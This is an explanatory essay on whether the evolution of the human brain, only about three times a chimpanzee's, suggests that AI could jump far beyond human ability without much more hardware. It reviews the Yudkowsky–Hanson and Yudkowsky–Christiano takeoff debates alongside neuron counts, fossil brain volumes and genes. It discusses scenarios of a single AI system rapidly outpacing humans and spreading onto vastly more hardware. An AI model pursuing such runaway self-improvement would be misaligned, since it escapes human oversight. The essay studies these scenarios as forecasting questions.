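# Does a jump in intelligence need much more hardware? Human evolution as evidence about AI takeoff

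## What is the argument from human evolution to AI takeoff?

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Nobody has observed a complete takeoff, so people who want to know how long one would last look for comparisons, most commonly the origin of humans. The human and chimpanzee lines split a few million years ago. Humans went on to farm, write and land on the Moon, with brains only three to four times as large as a chimpanzee's. Some writers conclude that AI could also improve suddenly, and without much more computing hardware.

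The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so could build a successor better than itself. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" but gave no rate for it. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky addressed that gap by examining how much further improvement a mind gets from working on improving minds. Human evolution is one of his main pieces of evidence.

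### Fast and slow takeoff

A fast takeoff, called a "hard takeoff" in older texts, comes too quickly for years of visibly accelerating change to precede it. Slow takeoff, which some writers call continuous, is defined more exactly in "Takeoff Speeds", a 2018 essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay in writing, passage by passage.

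Even a "slow" takeoff would be much faster than present economic growth. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, while at 3% a year, the present rate in Christiano's essay, doubling takes about 23 years. Both camps therefore expect change far outside ordinary economic experience, but they disagree about what comes before the most powerful systems. Christiano expects weaker AI to have transformed the economy already, whereas Yudkowsky expects growth to stay near 5% a year until a very capable AI abruptly ends the trend. Neither position entirely excludes the other. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

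A weakness of this definition is that it measures output, while an argument from brains is about ability. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes an AI sector that improves steadily for years while it is still a small part of the economy, then outgrows everything else. World output might then double in one year without having first doubled in four, even though the technology improved gradually. Yudkowsky adds that regulation can hold output down long after the technology works. His example is vaccines, which people can already design in a day, with bureaucracy taking up the rest of the time. Anyone who reasons from chimpanzees to world output therefore also needs an assumption about how quickly ability turns into production.

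### Hardware, algorithms and effective intelligence

Three more terms need defining, because much of the dispute comes from confusing them. Hardware is the physical means of computing, which in AI includes chips, memory and power, and in a brain includes neurons, connections and energy. An algorithm is how the hardware is organised and used, which in a brain includes its wiring and learning rules. Effective intelligence is what a mind can do across many kinds of task, regardless of how much hardware it runs on.

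Two computers with identical chips can differ enormously in effective intelligence if one runs a better program, and two brains of the same size could differ in the same way. So we can't determine how much of the human advantage came from hardware by comparing brain sizes alone.

### Where the argument comes from

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued for several weeks, mostly in alternating blog posts, over whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts ("foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff). Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools help its staff make better tools, and which plans to repeat this process in private until it can dominate most industries. He then gave the nearest real case, Douglas Engelbart's team, which built its own tools to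 make itself more productive and demonstrated the computer mouse and networked, on-screen editing in 1968. The team did not take over any industry, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson asked why a small team of AI minds should do any better.

Yudkowsky needed a real case of something far outpacing its competitors, and he chose human brains. His post "Surprised by Brains" includes a dialogue, set long before civilisation, between a Believer who expects hominins to leave every other animal behind and a Skeptic who finds this absurd. Hominins, called "hominids" in older texts, are members of the human line since it split from the chimpanzee line. The Skeptic reasons, plausibly but quite wrongly, that because chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with hominins, they will be 95% as good at trading ideas if hominins turn out to be good at it.

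Hanson answered that early humans kept their brain innovations to themselves because useful genes cannot cross from one species to another, whereas human inventions spread by imitation. In this reply he accepted that there was a jump but denied that a single AI project could keep one to itself, which is a separate dispute from the one about hardware and speed. Elsewhere in the debate, he also doubted that brain design made the difference at all, and suggested that chimpanzees might instead lack the right social instincts.

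"Hard Takeoff", a December 2008 post that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint as a chapter, gave the comparison its best-known form. In it, Yudkowsky writes that the gap between chimpanzees and humans "lightly suggests" a critical threshold in general intelligence, as if a machine became far more powerful once somebody added the last gear. He says the missing gear cannot be literal, because natural selection does not build a nearly complete machine and leave it idle until the last part arrives. He offers the threshold only tentatively, since a few million years is long enough for a good deal of complex adaptation, and the gap could be the sum of a cascade in which each change made the next more likely or more useful. He also allows that all of this may be irrelevant to AI built by human programmers.

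Whether the jump in human intelligence was a threshold or a cascade matters for forecasting AI progress. With a threshold, developers could watch a system closely and see little change before a large jump in its abilities. A cascade has intermediate steps that someone might notice, although they could still follow one another too quickly for anyone to respond.

"Hard Takeoff" also argues that how much ability extra computing adds depends on the algorithm that uses it. Chess programs of the time usually needed exponentially more search to climb the rankings at a steady rate, while human players seemed to climb steadily with steadily more study. Yudkowsky's explanation is that Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, searched the raw tree of possible moves, while Kasparov searched the regularities of the game. In his view, hominin evolution shows that improving algorithms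 can lead to human intelligence without exponentially more computing.

By 2013 he was putting the case more firmly. Yudkowsky sets out three possibilities for an AI that works on improving itself:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", each further gain costs so much more than the last that progress dies away.
- In an "intelligence combustion", AI speeds up growth across the whole economy, gradually and with no single system far ahead. He attributes roughly this view to Hanson, whose forecast was hardly sluggish: a world economy that doubles every month to every year.
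- In an "intelligence explosion", improvements pay for further improvements so quickly that one system pulls away from human ability.

The hominin record is his leading evidence against the fizzle. He argues that if each gain had been much harder than the last, the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans should have taken about ten times as long as the step to *Homo erectus* from *Australopithecus*, an earlier and smaller-brained hominin. It did not take that much longer. In a footnote he calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified".

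Yudkowsky used the comparison again in his 2021 debate with Christiano. Christiano argues that change will be gradual because an incredibly intelligent AI will be preceded by a slightly worse one, which will transform the world almost as much. Yudkowsky more or less accepts that the slightly worse AI will come first, but disputes that its impact will be almost as large. He argues that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans but nothing close to 10% of the impact on their environment.

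### The premises

Written out as steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Humans are far more capable than chimpanzees.
2. Human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains.
3. The change was quick by evolutionary standards.
4. So large gains in effective intelligence need neither much more hardware nor ever longer effort.
5. AI development resembles evolution in the relevant respects.

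The conclusion is that AI, too, could become far more capable in a short time, on hardware not much larger than it already had.

Steps 1 to 3 report what happened to one lineage. Hardly anyone disputes that humans do far more than chimpanzees, but it is less clear what exactly the difference measures. Yudkowsky concedes that there are many more humans than chimpanzees and that humans communicate much better, so the Moon landing overstates what a single human brain adds. He also observes that natural selection worked in essentially the same way throughout the evolution of mammals, which gives some support to the claim about speed. If the process stayed the same and progress did not slow, further progress was probably not becoming drastically harder, at least over that period.

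The evidence supports a weak reading of step 4 much better than a strong one. The weak reading is that large gains in intelligence do not always require enormous increases in hardware. One example is enough to show this, and hominins are one, since they did not need brains a hundred times larger, even after millions of years of improvement in the algorithms. The strong reading is that large gains generally require little extra hardware, including gains beyond the human level. A single lineage that stopped at the human level cannot establish this. Yudkowsky considers most of the differences between humans and chimpanzees "almost certainly algorithmic", and he concludes that the fourfold difference in brain size is therefore very little evidence of what a larger brain would achieve with the same algorithms.

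The two sides disagree most about the analogy in step 5. Natural selection has no foresight and keeps random changes that help an animal reproduce, whereas AI developers choose a goal and plan towards it. Yudkowsky takes this difference as a reason to expect more from AI, since even an inefficient process without foresight produced the jump. Christiano instead expects no jump, because people will be aiming at usefulness from the start.

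### Two claims in one

The conclusion joins a claim about hardware to a claim about speed, and either could be true without the other.

The hardware claim could be right and takeoff could still be slow. Existing chips might be able to run human-level and much better algorithms, but finding those algorithms might take thousands of small discoveries spread over decades. Hanson's view of innovation is close to this. He holds that most progress comes from accumulating small gains, so he could accept all the claims about brain size without expecting a sudden takeoff.

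Even if each gain in intelligence needs much more hardware, takeoff would be fast if that hardware were easy to get. An AI project might rent or buy a thousand times more computing power within months. In "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky contrasts hominin brains, which by his figures grew about fivefold in five million years, with an AI that spreads onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

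The claim about hardware rests on brain size, and the claim about speed rests on dates. A few million years is quick only relative to the more than 500 million years for which animals have had brains, of which it is about 1%. We can't use that fraction to predict the length of an AI takeoff. Applied to AI research, which began as a field in the 1950s, it would give well under a year, but a year of AI research in 2026 involves vastly more people and computing than a year in 1960, and there is no fixed way to convert generations of apes into years of engineering. Yudkowsky's own version is sounder because it compares one evolutionary interval with another. It is evidence about whether improving intelligence was getting harder, but it doesn't settle how many years a takeoff would last.

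### The main replies

Four replies recur in the debate. One is that the hardware needed may well rise exponentially, multiplying by the same factor with each equal step in ability, but that the large increases lie beyond the range that hominin brains covered. Another is that natural selection improved brains from outside, so the evolutionary record contains no example of the feedback Good described, in which an intelligence improves itself. Yudkowsky uses the same fact as a reason to expect AI to improve faster.

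One reply is that humans owe their advantage largely to culture, the knowledge that grows from one generation to the next. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, calls evolution a bad analogy for AI training partly because what a generation of animals learns in its lifetime is lost when it dies. In the last reply, Christiano argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the accumulation of culture, so their lack of these things does not show that such abilities are hard to reach gradually. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls this the "changing selection pressures argument".

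## How much larger is the human brain, and what else changed in it?

The figure of "three to four times" comes from measurements of volume. The space inside a skull is only slightly larger than the brain it held, so palaeontologists can measure both fossils and living species by casting or scanning the inside of the skull. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) gives an average of 405 ml for living chimpanzees and 1,330 ml for living humans, a factor of 3.3, which many writers round to "three times".

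"Four times" usually refers to growth since the first hominins. *Sahelanthropus tchadensis*, which may be the oldest known hominin, lived about seven million years ago and had a brain of 360–370 ml, a little smaller than a chimpanzee's. The brains of *Homo sapiens* in the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended about 12,000 years ago, averaged 1,499 ml, about four times as much. Yudkowsky's figure of fivefold growth requires comparing that average with 300 ml, the lowest estimate for another early hominin, *Ardipithecus ramidus*.

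These factors are easier to compare as doublings. A factor of 3 is 1.6 doublings, a factor of 4 is 2, and a factor of 5 is 2.3. So "three times" and "five times" differ by less than one doubling.

### Counting neurons

Volume is an indirect measure of hardware, because brains of equal size can contain very different numbers of neurons. For a long time nobody had good neuron counts. Textbooks commonly put the human total at 100 billion, but Herculano-Houzel (2009) reports in *The Human Brain in Numbers* that none of the senior neuroscientists her laboratory asked could name an original source for that figure.

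The older way to count was stereology, in which researchers count the cells in small sample volumes of thinly sliced tissue and multiply up. It works poorly for whole brains because the density of neurons varies so much from place to place. Herculano-Houzel and her colleague Roberto Lent got around this by destroying the structure of the tissue. Their method, the isotropic fractionator, has these steps:

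1. Cut the brain into its main regions.
2. Grind each region in a detergent that breaks the cell membranes but leaves the nuclei whole. Since each cell has one nucleus, counting nuclei counts cells.
3. Stir the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread, then count those in a small sample and scale up to the full volume.
4. Add an antibody that binds to a protein in the nuclei of neurons, to find what share of the cells are neurons.

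Stereology and the fractionator give similar counts in a region small enough for both. *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* reports 695 million neurons in a chimpanzee's primary visual cortex by stereology, and 658 million by the fractionator and its automated version.

The new method gave a count of about 86 billion neurons for the human brain. About 16 billion were in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception, planning and language. About 69 billion were in the cerebellum, a much smaller structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement and contributes to thought.

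The figure of 86 billion neurons is uncertain. It is the average of four male brains, and Goriely (2024) points out in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that with so few brains the true average could lie anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. Five elderly women's brains, counted later with the same method, averaged only 67 billion, and he finds no convincing explanation for the gap. Lent (2025) defends the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*. Christopher von Bartheld, who also replied to Goriely, accepts that brains vary a good deal but considers rough averages worth having, according to Darwinian Conservatism's *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026). Goriely is right about the statistics, but the comparison with chimpanzees holds even with an error of this size.

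### A scaled-up primate brain

Herculano-Houzel calls the human brain "a linearly scaled-up primate brain". Her group counted neurons in several non-human primate species and fitted a curve to the results. In primates, brain mass is nearly proportional to the number of neurons. It rises with that number raised to the power 1.056, so a primate brain with ten times the neurons is about 11 times as heavy. In rodents the power is 1.55, because their neurons get bigger as they become more numerous, and a brain with ten times the neurons is 35 times as heavy.

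When the group tested the curve on humans, it predicted 93 billion neurons for a 1.5 kg primate brain, close to the 86 billion they had counted. A rodent brain of the same weight would have only 12 billion. Humans therefore have about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of this size, although the size itself is unusual.

"Linearly" refers to cell numbers and does not imply that ability grows in proportion to them. Herculano-Houzel suggests that ability may grow much faster than the number of neurons, because neurons work in combination. She also allows that there may be a threshold and that particular arrangements of neurons may matter, but her counts don't test any of these ideas.

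For a chimpanzee brain of about 400 g, the same curve gives an estimate of roughly 27 billion neurons, which makes the human total about 3.2 times as large. The factor would be 2.3 if the true human average were 61 billion and 3.7 if it were 99 billion, the outer limits of Goriely's two intervals. In either case, the increase is between one and two doublings.

The increase in the cortex is smaller. Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* quotes Herculano-Houzel's figures of 16 billion cortical neurons in humans, 9 billion in gorillas and orangutans, and 6–7 billion in chimpanzees. A 2024 review, *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, says humans have roughly twice as many as other great apes, or about 8 billion more. This factor of two is only a rough average, because human cortical counts also vary widely. *The uniqueness of the human brain*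 lists three studies whose individual results run from about 7 to 32 billion.

*Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* found that the brains of different rodents and primates use roughly the same amount of energy per neuron. It combined neuron counts with published measurements of the brain's glucose and oxygen use in awake, resting animals. Chimpanzees were not in the sample, but if they fit the pattern, a human brain uses about three times as much energy as theirs. The human brain makes up 2% of the body's mass and uses about a fifth of its energy at rest.

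| | Chimpanzee | Human | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain volume | 405 ml | 1,330 ml | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Neurons in the whole brain | about 27 billion (estimate) | about 86 billion | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Neurons in the cortex | 6–8 billion | about 16 billion | 2–2.7 | 1–1.4 |
| Brain energy use | | | about 3 (estimate) | about 1.7 |
| Length of pregnancy | 35 weeks | 38 weeks | 1.1 | 0.1 |

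*A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* gives the figures for pregnancy. Most of the difference in how long humans and chimpanzees take to mature comes after birth. Wild chimpanzees usually have their first infant in their early teens, and women in foraging societies in their late teens, so humans spend several more years learning before they have children.

### Elephants and whales

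The total number of neurons doesn't explain why people are more capable than elephants. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) used the fractionator to count the neurons in the brain of one adult male African elephant. The brain weighed 4.6 kg and contained 257 billion neurons, three times the human number, but 251 billion of them (97.5%) were in the cerebellum. The cortex had only 5.6 billion, although it was more than twice as heavy as a human's.

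The researchers suggest that the elephant's enormous cerebellum may process signals from the trunk, or the very low sounds elephants use to communicate. The additional neurons there have not given elephants human abilities. Elephants are worse than chimpanzees at using tools and recognising themselves in a mirror, according to *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals*.

Herculano-Houzel and colleagues conclude that the number of neurons in the cortex is a better guide to cognitive ability. Humans rank first on this measure, and chimpanzees rank slightly above elephants. It is less convincing among the great apes, since gorillas have more cortical neurons than chimpanzees but no obvious advantage in ability.

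Whales could be a more serious problem for this idea. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* describes a disagreement between the two counting methods. Stereology has given the pilot whale more than 37 billion cortical neurons, over twice the human number, while researchers who use the fractionator predict about 3 billion. If the higher count is right, the number of cortical neurons doesn't rank humans above whales, just as the total number of neurons doesn't rank them above elephants.

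The encephalization quotient, which divides an animal's brain size by the brain size expected for its body size, doesn't solve the problem either. Humans score highest, but capuchin monkeys score well above gorillas, even though gorillas do better on cognitive tests. None of these simple measures reliably predicts ability across all mammals. Comparing humans with chimpanzees is safer because the two species are closely related and their brains have the same basic layout.

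### The fossil series

Tattersall and colleagues list average volumes for most known hominin species. The main steps are these:

| Hominin | When it lived (years ago) | Average volume | Compared with a chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | about 7 million | 360–370 ml | 0.9 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million | 446 ml | 1.1 |
| Fossils from Dmanisi, Georgia | about 1.9 million | 640 ml | 1.6 |
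| *Homo erectus* | from about 2 million | 959 ml | 2.4 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | about 600,000–300,000 | 1,227 ml | 3.0 |
| Neanderthals | until about 40,000 | 1,415 ml | 3.5 |
| *Homo sapiens*, Pleistocene | until about 12,000 | 1,499 ml | 3.7 |
| *Homo sapiens*, today | | 1,330 ml | 3.3 |

Several averages are based on very few skulls: one for *Sahelanthropus*, four for *Australopithecus afarensis* and five for the Dmanisi group. The *Homo erectus* average covers skulls from Java and China that range from 780 to 1,225 ml.

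For roughly the first half of hominin history, brains stayed close to the size of a chimpanzee's. Brain size doubled twice between *Sahelanthropus* and Pleistocene humans, and about 1.7 of those doublings came after *Australopithecus afarensis*. Brains have since shrunk, and people today have brains about 11% smaller than the Pleistocene average and smaller than those of Neanderthals. Tattersall and colleagues infer that modern human thought departed from the long trend towards larger brains, and they credit it to the invention of language by a species whose brain could already support it. The decline shows that people could become more capable without further growth in brain volume. It is much weaker evidence about language, since brain size alone cannot show when language began.

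### Did brains grow within species or between them?

Average brain size could have risen over time because brains grew gradually within each species, or because brain size stayed much the same within each species while larger-brained species appeared and replaced smaller-brained ones.

Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (2024). They collected 285 fossil brain volumes, with dates and body sizes, and built a statistical model of brain size that accounted for how the species are related. They estimated the effect of time twice, once from differences between species averages and once from differences between earlier and later members of the same species. They found that brains grew over time within species, but that across species, after adjusting for body size, a later date did not by itself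 predict a larger brain. The number of times a lineage had split into new species also made no significant difference to brain size, which counts against the theory that brains grew in short bursts as new species formed.

Brains also grew faster within later species, and fastest within Neanderthals. Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, had already found that growth in brain size relative to body size sped up among hominins. Püschel and colleagues add that this acceleration happened within species. They consider it consistent with feedback between brains and culture, technology or language, but their model does not test what caused the growth.

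Tattersall and colleagues read the record differently. They describe the growth in brain size as "extremely episodic and irregular" and find that it happened separately in at least three lineages of *Homo*. They also argue that their field assigns too many fossils to too few species. If they are right, some of the apparent growth within a species could be one species replacing another.

To account for uncertainty, Püschel and colleagues repeated their analysis 1,000 times, drawing dates, disputed species labels and missing body sizes at random within plausible limits. They then tried other assumptions and got much the same result. But 184 of the 285 specimens were missing body sizes, and several of the alternative classifications merged species, whereas Tattersall's objection implies that they should be split. Growth within species is the better supported of the two views, but the case for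 it depends on where the boundaries between species lie.

### The small-brained exceptions

Two late species do not fit the trend. *Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa about 300,000 years ago. Its brain measured 465–560 ml, less than half the size of some other hominins' brains at the time. *Homo floresiensis*, which stood about a metre tall, lived on the Indonesian island of Flores between about 100,000 and 50,000 years ago. Its one measured skull held 426 ml, barely more than a chimpanzee's. Tattersall and colleagues doubt that either species belongs in *Homo*. Püschel and colleagues checked whether the two species distorted their results and found that they did not.

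Both matter here because of what they may have done with such small brains. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* credits *Homo floresiensis* with sophisticated tools and perhaps with navigation. Some archaeologists at first suspected that modern humans had made the tools, but most of them now appear to be older than any trace of modern humans on the island. The case for navigation is weaker, because animals also reach islands by drifting on vegetation.

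In 2023 the team that discovered *Homo naledi* argued that the species buried its dead and engraved the walls of a cave. Critics replied that natural processes could have moved and covered the bodies, and that nobody had dated the engravings. Until that dispute is settled, *Homo naledi* is poor evidence that a 500 ml brain can support ritual.

The tools of *Homo floresiensis* better support a more modest claim, that a hominin with a brain hardly larger than a chimpanzee's could make things that no living ape makes. The earliest stone tools also support this claim, since *Australopithecus* and its relatives showed no clear growth in brain size when such tools appeared. Something about these brains other than their volume must have differed from a chimpanzee's, but a skull preserves almost nothing of the brain's wiring.

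### How the cortex changed

Researchers have to compare living species to study how the brain's wiring changed. The basic plan has changed little. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports that the human cortex has the same layers as the cortex of other great apes, and the same cell types in similar proportions. Evolution seems to have added more of the repeating units that make up the cortex, and with them more cortical areas, which specialise in different tasks.

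Researchers have long argued about whether some areas grew more than others, mostly about the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that is important for planning. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats old measurements by the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann, in which this region made up nearly 30% of the cortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) counted cells instead and found that the region held about 8% of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. *Enlargement of the human prefrontal cortex and brain mentalizing network* (2025) compared brain volumes in humans, chimpanzees and macaques. Parts of the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes took up a larger share of the human brain, but the share of white matter, the fibers that connect distant regions, was the same in all three species.

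The 2016 and 2025 results can both be right, because one counts neurons and the other measures volume. A region can take up more space without gaining a larger share of the neurons if its neurons are further apart. Something similar seems to have happened across the whole human cortex. *Are Oligodendrocytes the Culprits or Victims in Alzheimer's Disease*, a 2025 paper, calculates that human neurons are packed two-thirds as densely as a chimpanzee's, based on a threefold difference in brain size and a twofold difference in cortical neurons. It attributes most of the extra space to glia, the cells that support neurons and insulate their connections. That part of the added volume contains no extra neurons, although better insulation can make the existing ones communicate faster.

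### Genes that add neurons

Neurons come from progenitor cells in the foetal brain, which divide to produce either more progenitors or neurons. If the early progenitors divide once more before they start producing neurons, their number doubles, and they can make roughly twice as many neurons. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* supports a similar explanation, in which small changes in gene regulation extend the brain's growth before birth. The human brain may therefore have tripled in size with less genetic change than such a large increase suggests.

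Several genes found only in humans affect this process. Most began as incomplete copies of older genes, and the shortened proteins that they produce interfere with the original protein or do something new. *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications* (2026) summarises what researchers think the best-known ones do:

- *NOTCH2NL* helps progenitors to renew themselves, so that the pool lasts longer.
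- *ARHGAP11B* increases the number of progenitors, especially the kind that are plentiful in species with a large cortex.
- *SRGAP2C* slows the maturation of synapses, the connections between neurons, and increases their density.

In the most direct experiment, researchers in 2020 inserted the gene *ARHGAP11B* into marmosets, small monkeys that lack it, and the foetuses developed a larger and more folded cortex. The gene can therefore enlarge a primate's cortex, but the researchers ended the pregnancies before birth, so they could not test whether it affects mental ability.

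This gene also cannot explain the timing on its own. *Origin and Evolution of Genes in Eukaryotes* (2025) dates it to about five million years ago, yet hominin brains were still close to chimpanzee size more than a million years later. Either the gene acquired its present effect later, or it needed other changes as well. The 2026 study found that *NOTCH2NL* probably multiplied independently in humans, chimpanzees and gorillas, so extra copies alone cannot explain the large human brain. The particular versions and their regulation presumably matter more. Genes also act in combination. *A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance* (2025) links one version of *NOTCH2NL* with a second human-specific gene in controlling the number of progenitors.

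### What counts as added hardware

The extra neurons and the energy to run them are clearly added hardware, and they amount to between one and two doublings. Connections between neurons are hardware too, but nobody has a comparable count of them for whole human and chimpanzee brains. If *SRGAP2C* gave each human neuron more synapses, the hardware grew by more than the number of neurons did.

The pattern of connections and the division of the cortex into areas are both part of the algorithm. A longer childhood gives the same brain more time to learn, without adding neurons. Slower maturation of synapses may do something similar by keeping connections open to change for longer, which would make it a change in how the brain learns.

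The two categories cannot be fully separated in biology. *SRGAP2C* changes both the number of synapses and how fast they mature. An added cortical area adds neurons, which researchers can count, but also a new arrangement of them, for which there is no unit of measurement.

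## Does a brain a few times larger show that a jump in intelligence needs little hardware?

A human brain has two to four times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, and its wiring also changed as it evolved. To learn anything about AI from this, we would need to know how much ability the extra neurons added, which nobody has measured. Yudkowsky tries to avoid this problem in "Returns on Brain Size", a section of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He first considers how much additional hardware the step to humans did not require, then asks why hominin brains grew at all when better algorithms could have let them shrink.

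### What the size of the brain rules out

Yudkowsky is arguing against the view that the hardware needed rises exponentially with ability, which would mean that machines much smarter than people need absurd amounts of computing power. He recalls hearing speakers dismiss superhuman AI on this ground several times, but admits he kept no references.

He replies that if the rule held for hominins, their brains should have grown enormously, even with millions of years of algorithmic improvement. A brain a hundred times the size of an *Australopithecus* brain would fill about 45 litres, more than half the volume of an adult's body. Hominin brains only roughly tripled in size, so the jump in intelligence did not need a hundredfold increase.

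How much this refutes depends on how many steps of ability lie between *Australopithecus* and humans. If there are ten and each doubles the hardware, the brain should have grown 1,024 times, far more than it did. With two steps, it should have grown four times, which is close to the actual increase. So the fossils rule out a steep exponential rise in the hardware needed over this range, but a gentle exponential fits them well.

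*Why AI may not foom*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, quotes an earlier and stronger claim by Yudkowsky, that the search for better brain designs met no diminishing returns "up to at least the human level". The essay objects that many things besides algorithms could have improved together, such as the density of neurons, the connections between them, the calories available from cooked food and the inclination to think things through. If these factors multiply, none of them needs to have changed much, since six increases of 25% would together give almost a fourfold gain. An AI that could rewrite its software but not get more hardware could make only some of these improvements.

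That is a fair objection to attributing the whole jump to algorithms, but it doesn't support the hundredfold claim. Neither does counting the time spent learning. If humans spend twice as long learning as chimpanzees do, with a brain 3.3 times as large, then brain size multiplied by learning time is 6.6 times the chimpanzee figure, or 2.7 doublings.

### Why brains grew instead of shrinking

The second half of the argument starts from the cost of running a brain. Energy that an animal spends on its brain is energy it can't spend on its immune system, muscles or offspring. Yudkowsky reasons as follows:

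1. Suppose an extra unit of energy would do more for an animal's reproduction in the immune system than in the brain. Mutations that move energy from the brain to the immune system will then spread.
2. As they spread, the immune system gains less from each further unit and the brain loses more. The shift stops when an extra unit is worth about the same in both places. This is the equilibrium.
3. Now a mutation improves the brain's algorithms, so that it can do its old work on 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%.
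4. The animal could keep the saving and have a smaller brain. It could also spend the saving, and more besides, on a larger brain that does more work.
5. Hominin brains got larger. More thinking must therefore still have been worth having, and more neurons must still have produced more thinking.

First, the brain might have shrunk instead if more thinking had stopped being useful. He compares this to someone whose rooms are already bright enough, and who buys efficient light bulbs to pay less for light. Likewise, a hunter who can already outwit a deer gains little from outwitting it by a wider margin.

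In the other case, more thinking would be useful, but extra neurons no longer provide much of it. Yudkowsky imagines meals that each need a bun and a hot dog. Every bun takes one unit of work. The first hot dog also takes one unit, and each one after that takes one more than the last. Nine meals therefore take 9 units for the buns and 45 for the hot dogs, 54 in all. A machine that makes the buns without any work frees 9 units, but the tenth hot dog takes 10, so there are still only nine meals. Similarly, if one part of a brain became much more efficient, another part that scaled badly could still limit the whole brain.

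Economists call the opposite outcome, in which efficiency raises total use, the Jevons paradox. William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that better steam engines would increase Britain's consumption of coal, because cheaper power would find more uses. Yudkowsky thinks hominin brains followed this pattern, with better algorithms making each neuron more useful, so that natural selection favored having more of them.

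He gives no formula, but a simple one shows what the argument needs. Let the work a brain does equal its size times its efficiency, and let its cost be proportional to its size. When efficiency doubles, the best size for the brain depends on how quickly the benefit of extra work tails off:

- If the benefit grows with the square root of the work, the best brain is twice as large.
- If it grows with the logarithm of the work, so that each doubling of work adds the same benefit, the best size does not change.
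- If it levels off towards a ceiling, with the shortfall halving each time the work doubles, the best brain is about 29% smaller.

The logarithm is the dividing line, and it is equivalent to the exponential-cost view, because equal benefits then require equal multiplications of the work. So if better algorithms made hominin brains grow, the benefits were tailing off more slowly than the exponential-cost view suggests. This result is stronger than the refutation of the hundredfold brain, but it applies only to benefits measured in offspring, and only over the range of brain sizes that hominins passed through.

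### Other reasons for a brain to grow

Even without better algorithms, the net benefit of a larger brain could have risen and moved the equilibrium. If cooking or hunting made food more plentiful, it became easier to meet a large brain's energy needs. Culture could have had a similar effect. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) explains larger brains through learning, since a brain is more useful when there is more worth learning.

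A more basic objection concerns the equilibrium itself. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) models how hominin brains and bodies evolved and how they grow within a lifetime. In the model, a female's genes set how she divides her energy for growth at each age among her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain learns skills that bring in more energy. Starting from brains and bodies of australopithecine size, the model reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species.

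*Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) describes the large human brain as a by-product of selection for fertility. In its model, natural selection acts on fertility, measured by the number of ovarian follicles ready to ovulate, and not directly on brain size. The brain grows because the genes that raise fertility later in life also enlarge it, provided that the environment is challenging and, it seems, that knowledge accumulates culturally.

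Yudkowsky's argument assumes that evolution could move energy freely between organs until extra energy would add equally to fitness in any of them. But the growth of different organs is linked, and a population can get stuck at the best arrangement this link allows, even if another would be better. In that case, a large brain does not prove that its last few neurons added as much to fitness as the same energy would have added elsewhere in the body.

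The model weakens the inference but doesn't refute it. Brains still help make up for the energy they use, since skills bring in energy that the female can use for reproduction. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles also report that brain growth to human size requires a change from strongly to weakly diminishing returns on learning, which is close to the rise in returns that Yudkowsky inferred. The model can't test how ability depends on brain size, though, because it assumes that adult skill is proportional to adult brain mass. It also simplifies a good deal by assuming that females reproduce by cloning and have the same chance of survival at every age.

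### What Yudkowsky concedes

Yudkowsky says his argument gives almost no numbers, because brain size and algorithms changed together. He doubts that enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain would have been enough to make a human. Organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so he would expect the change to have taken much less time if only size had mattered.

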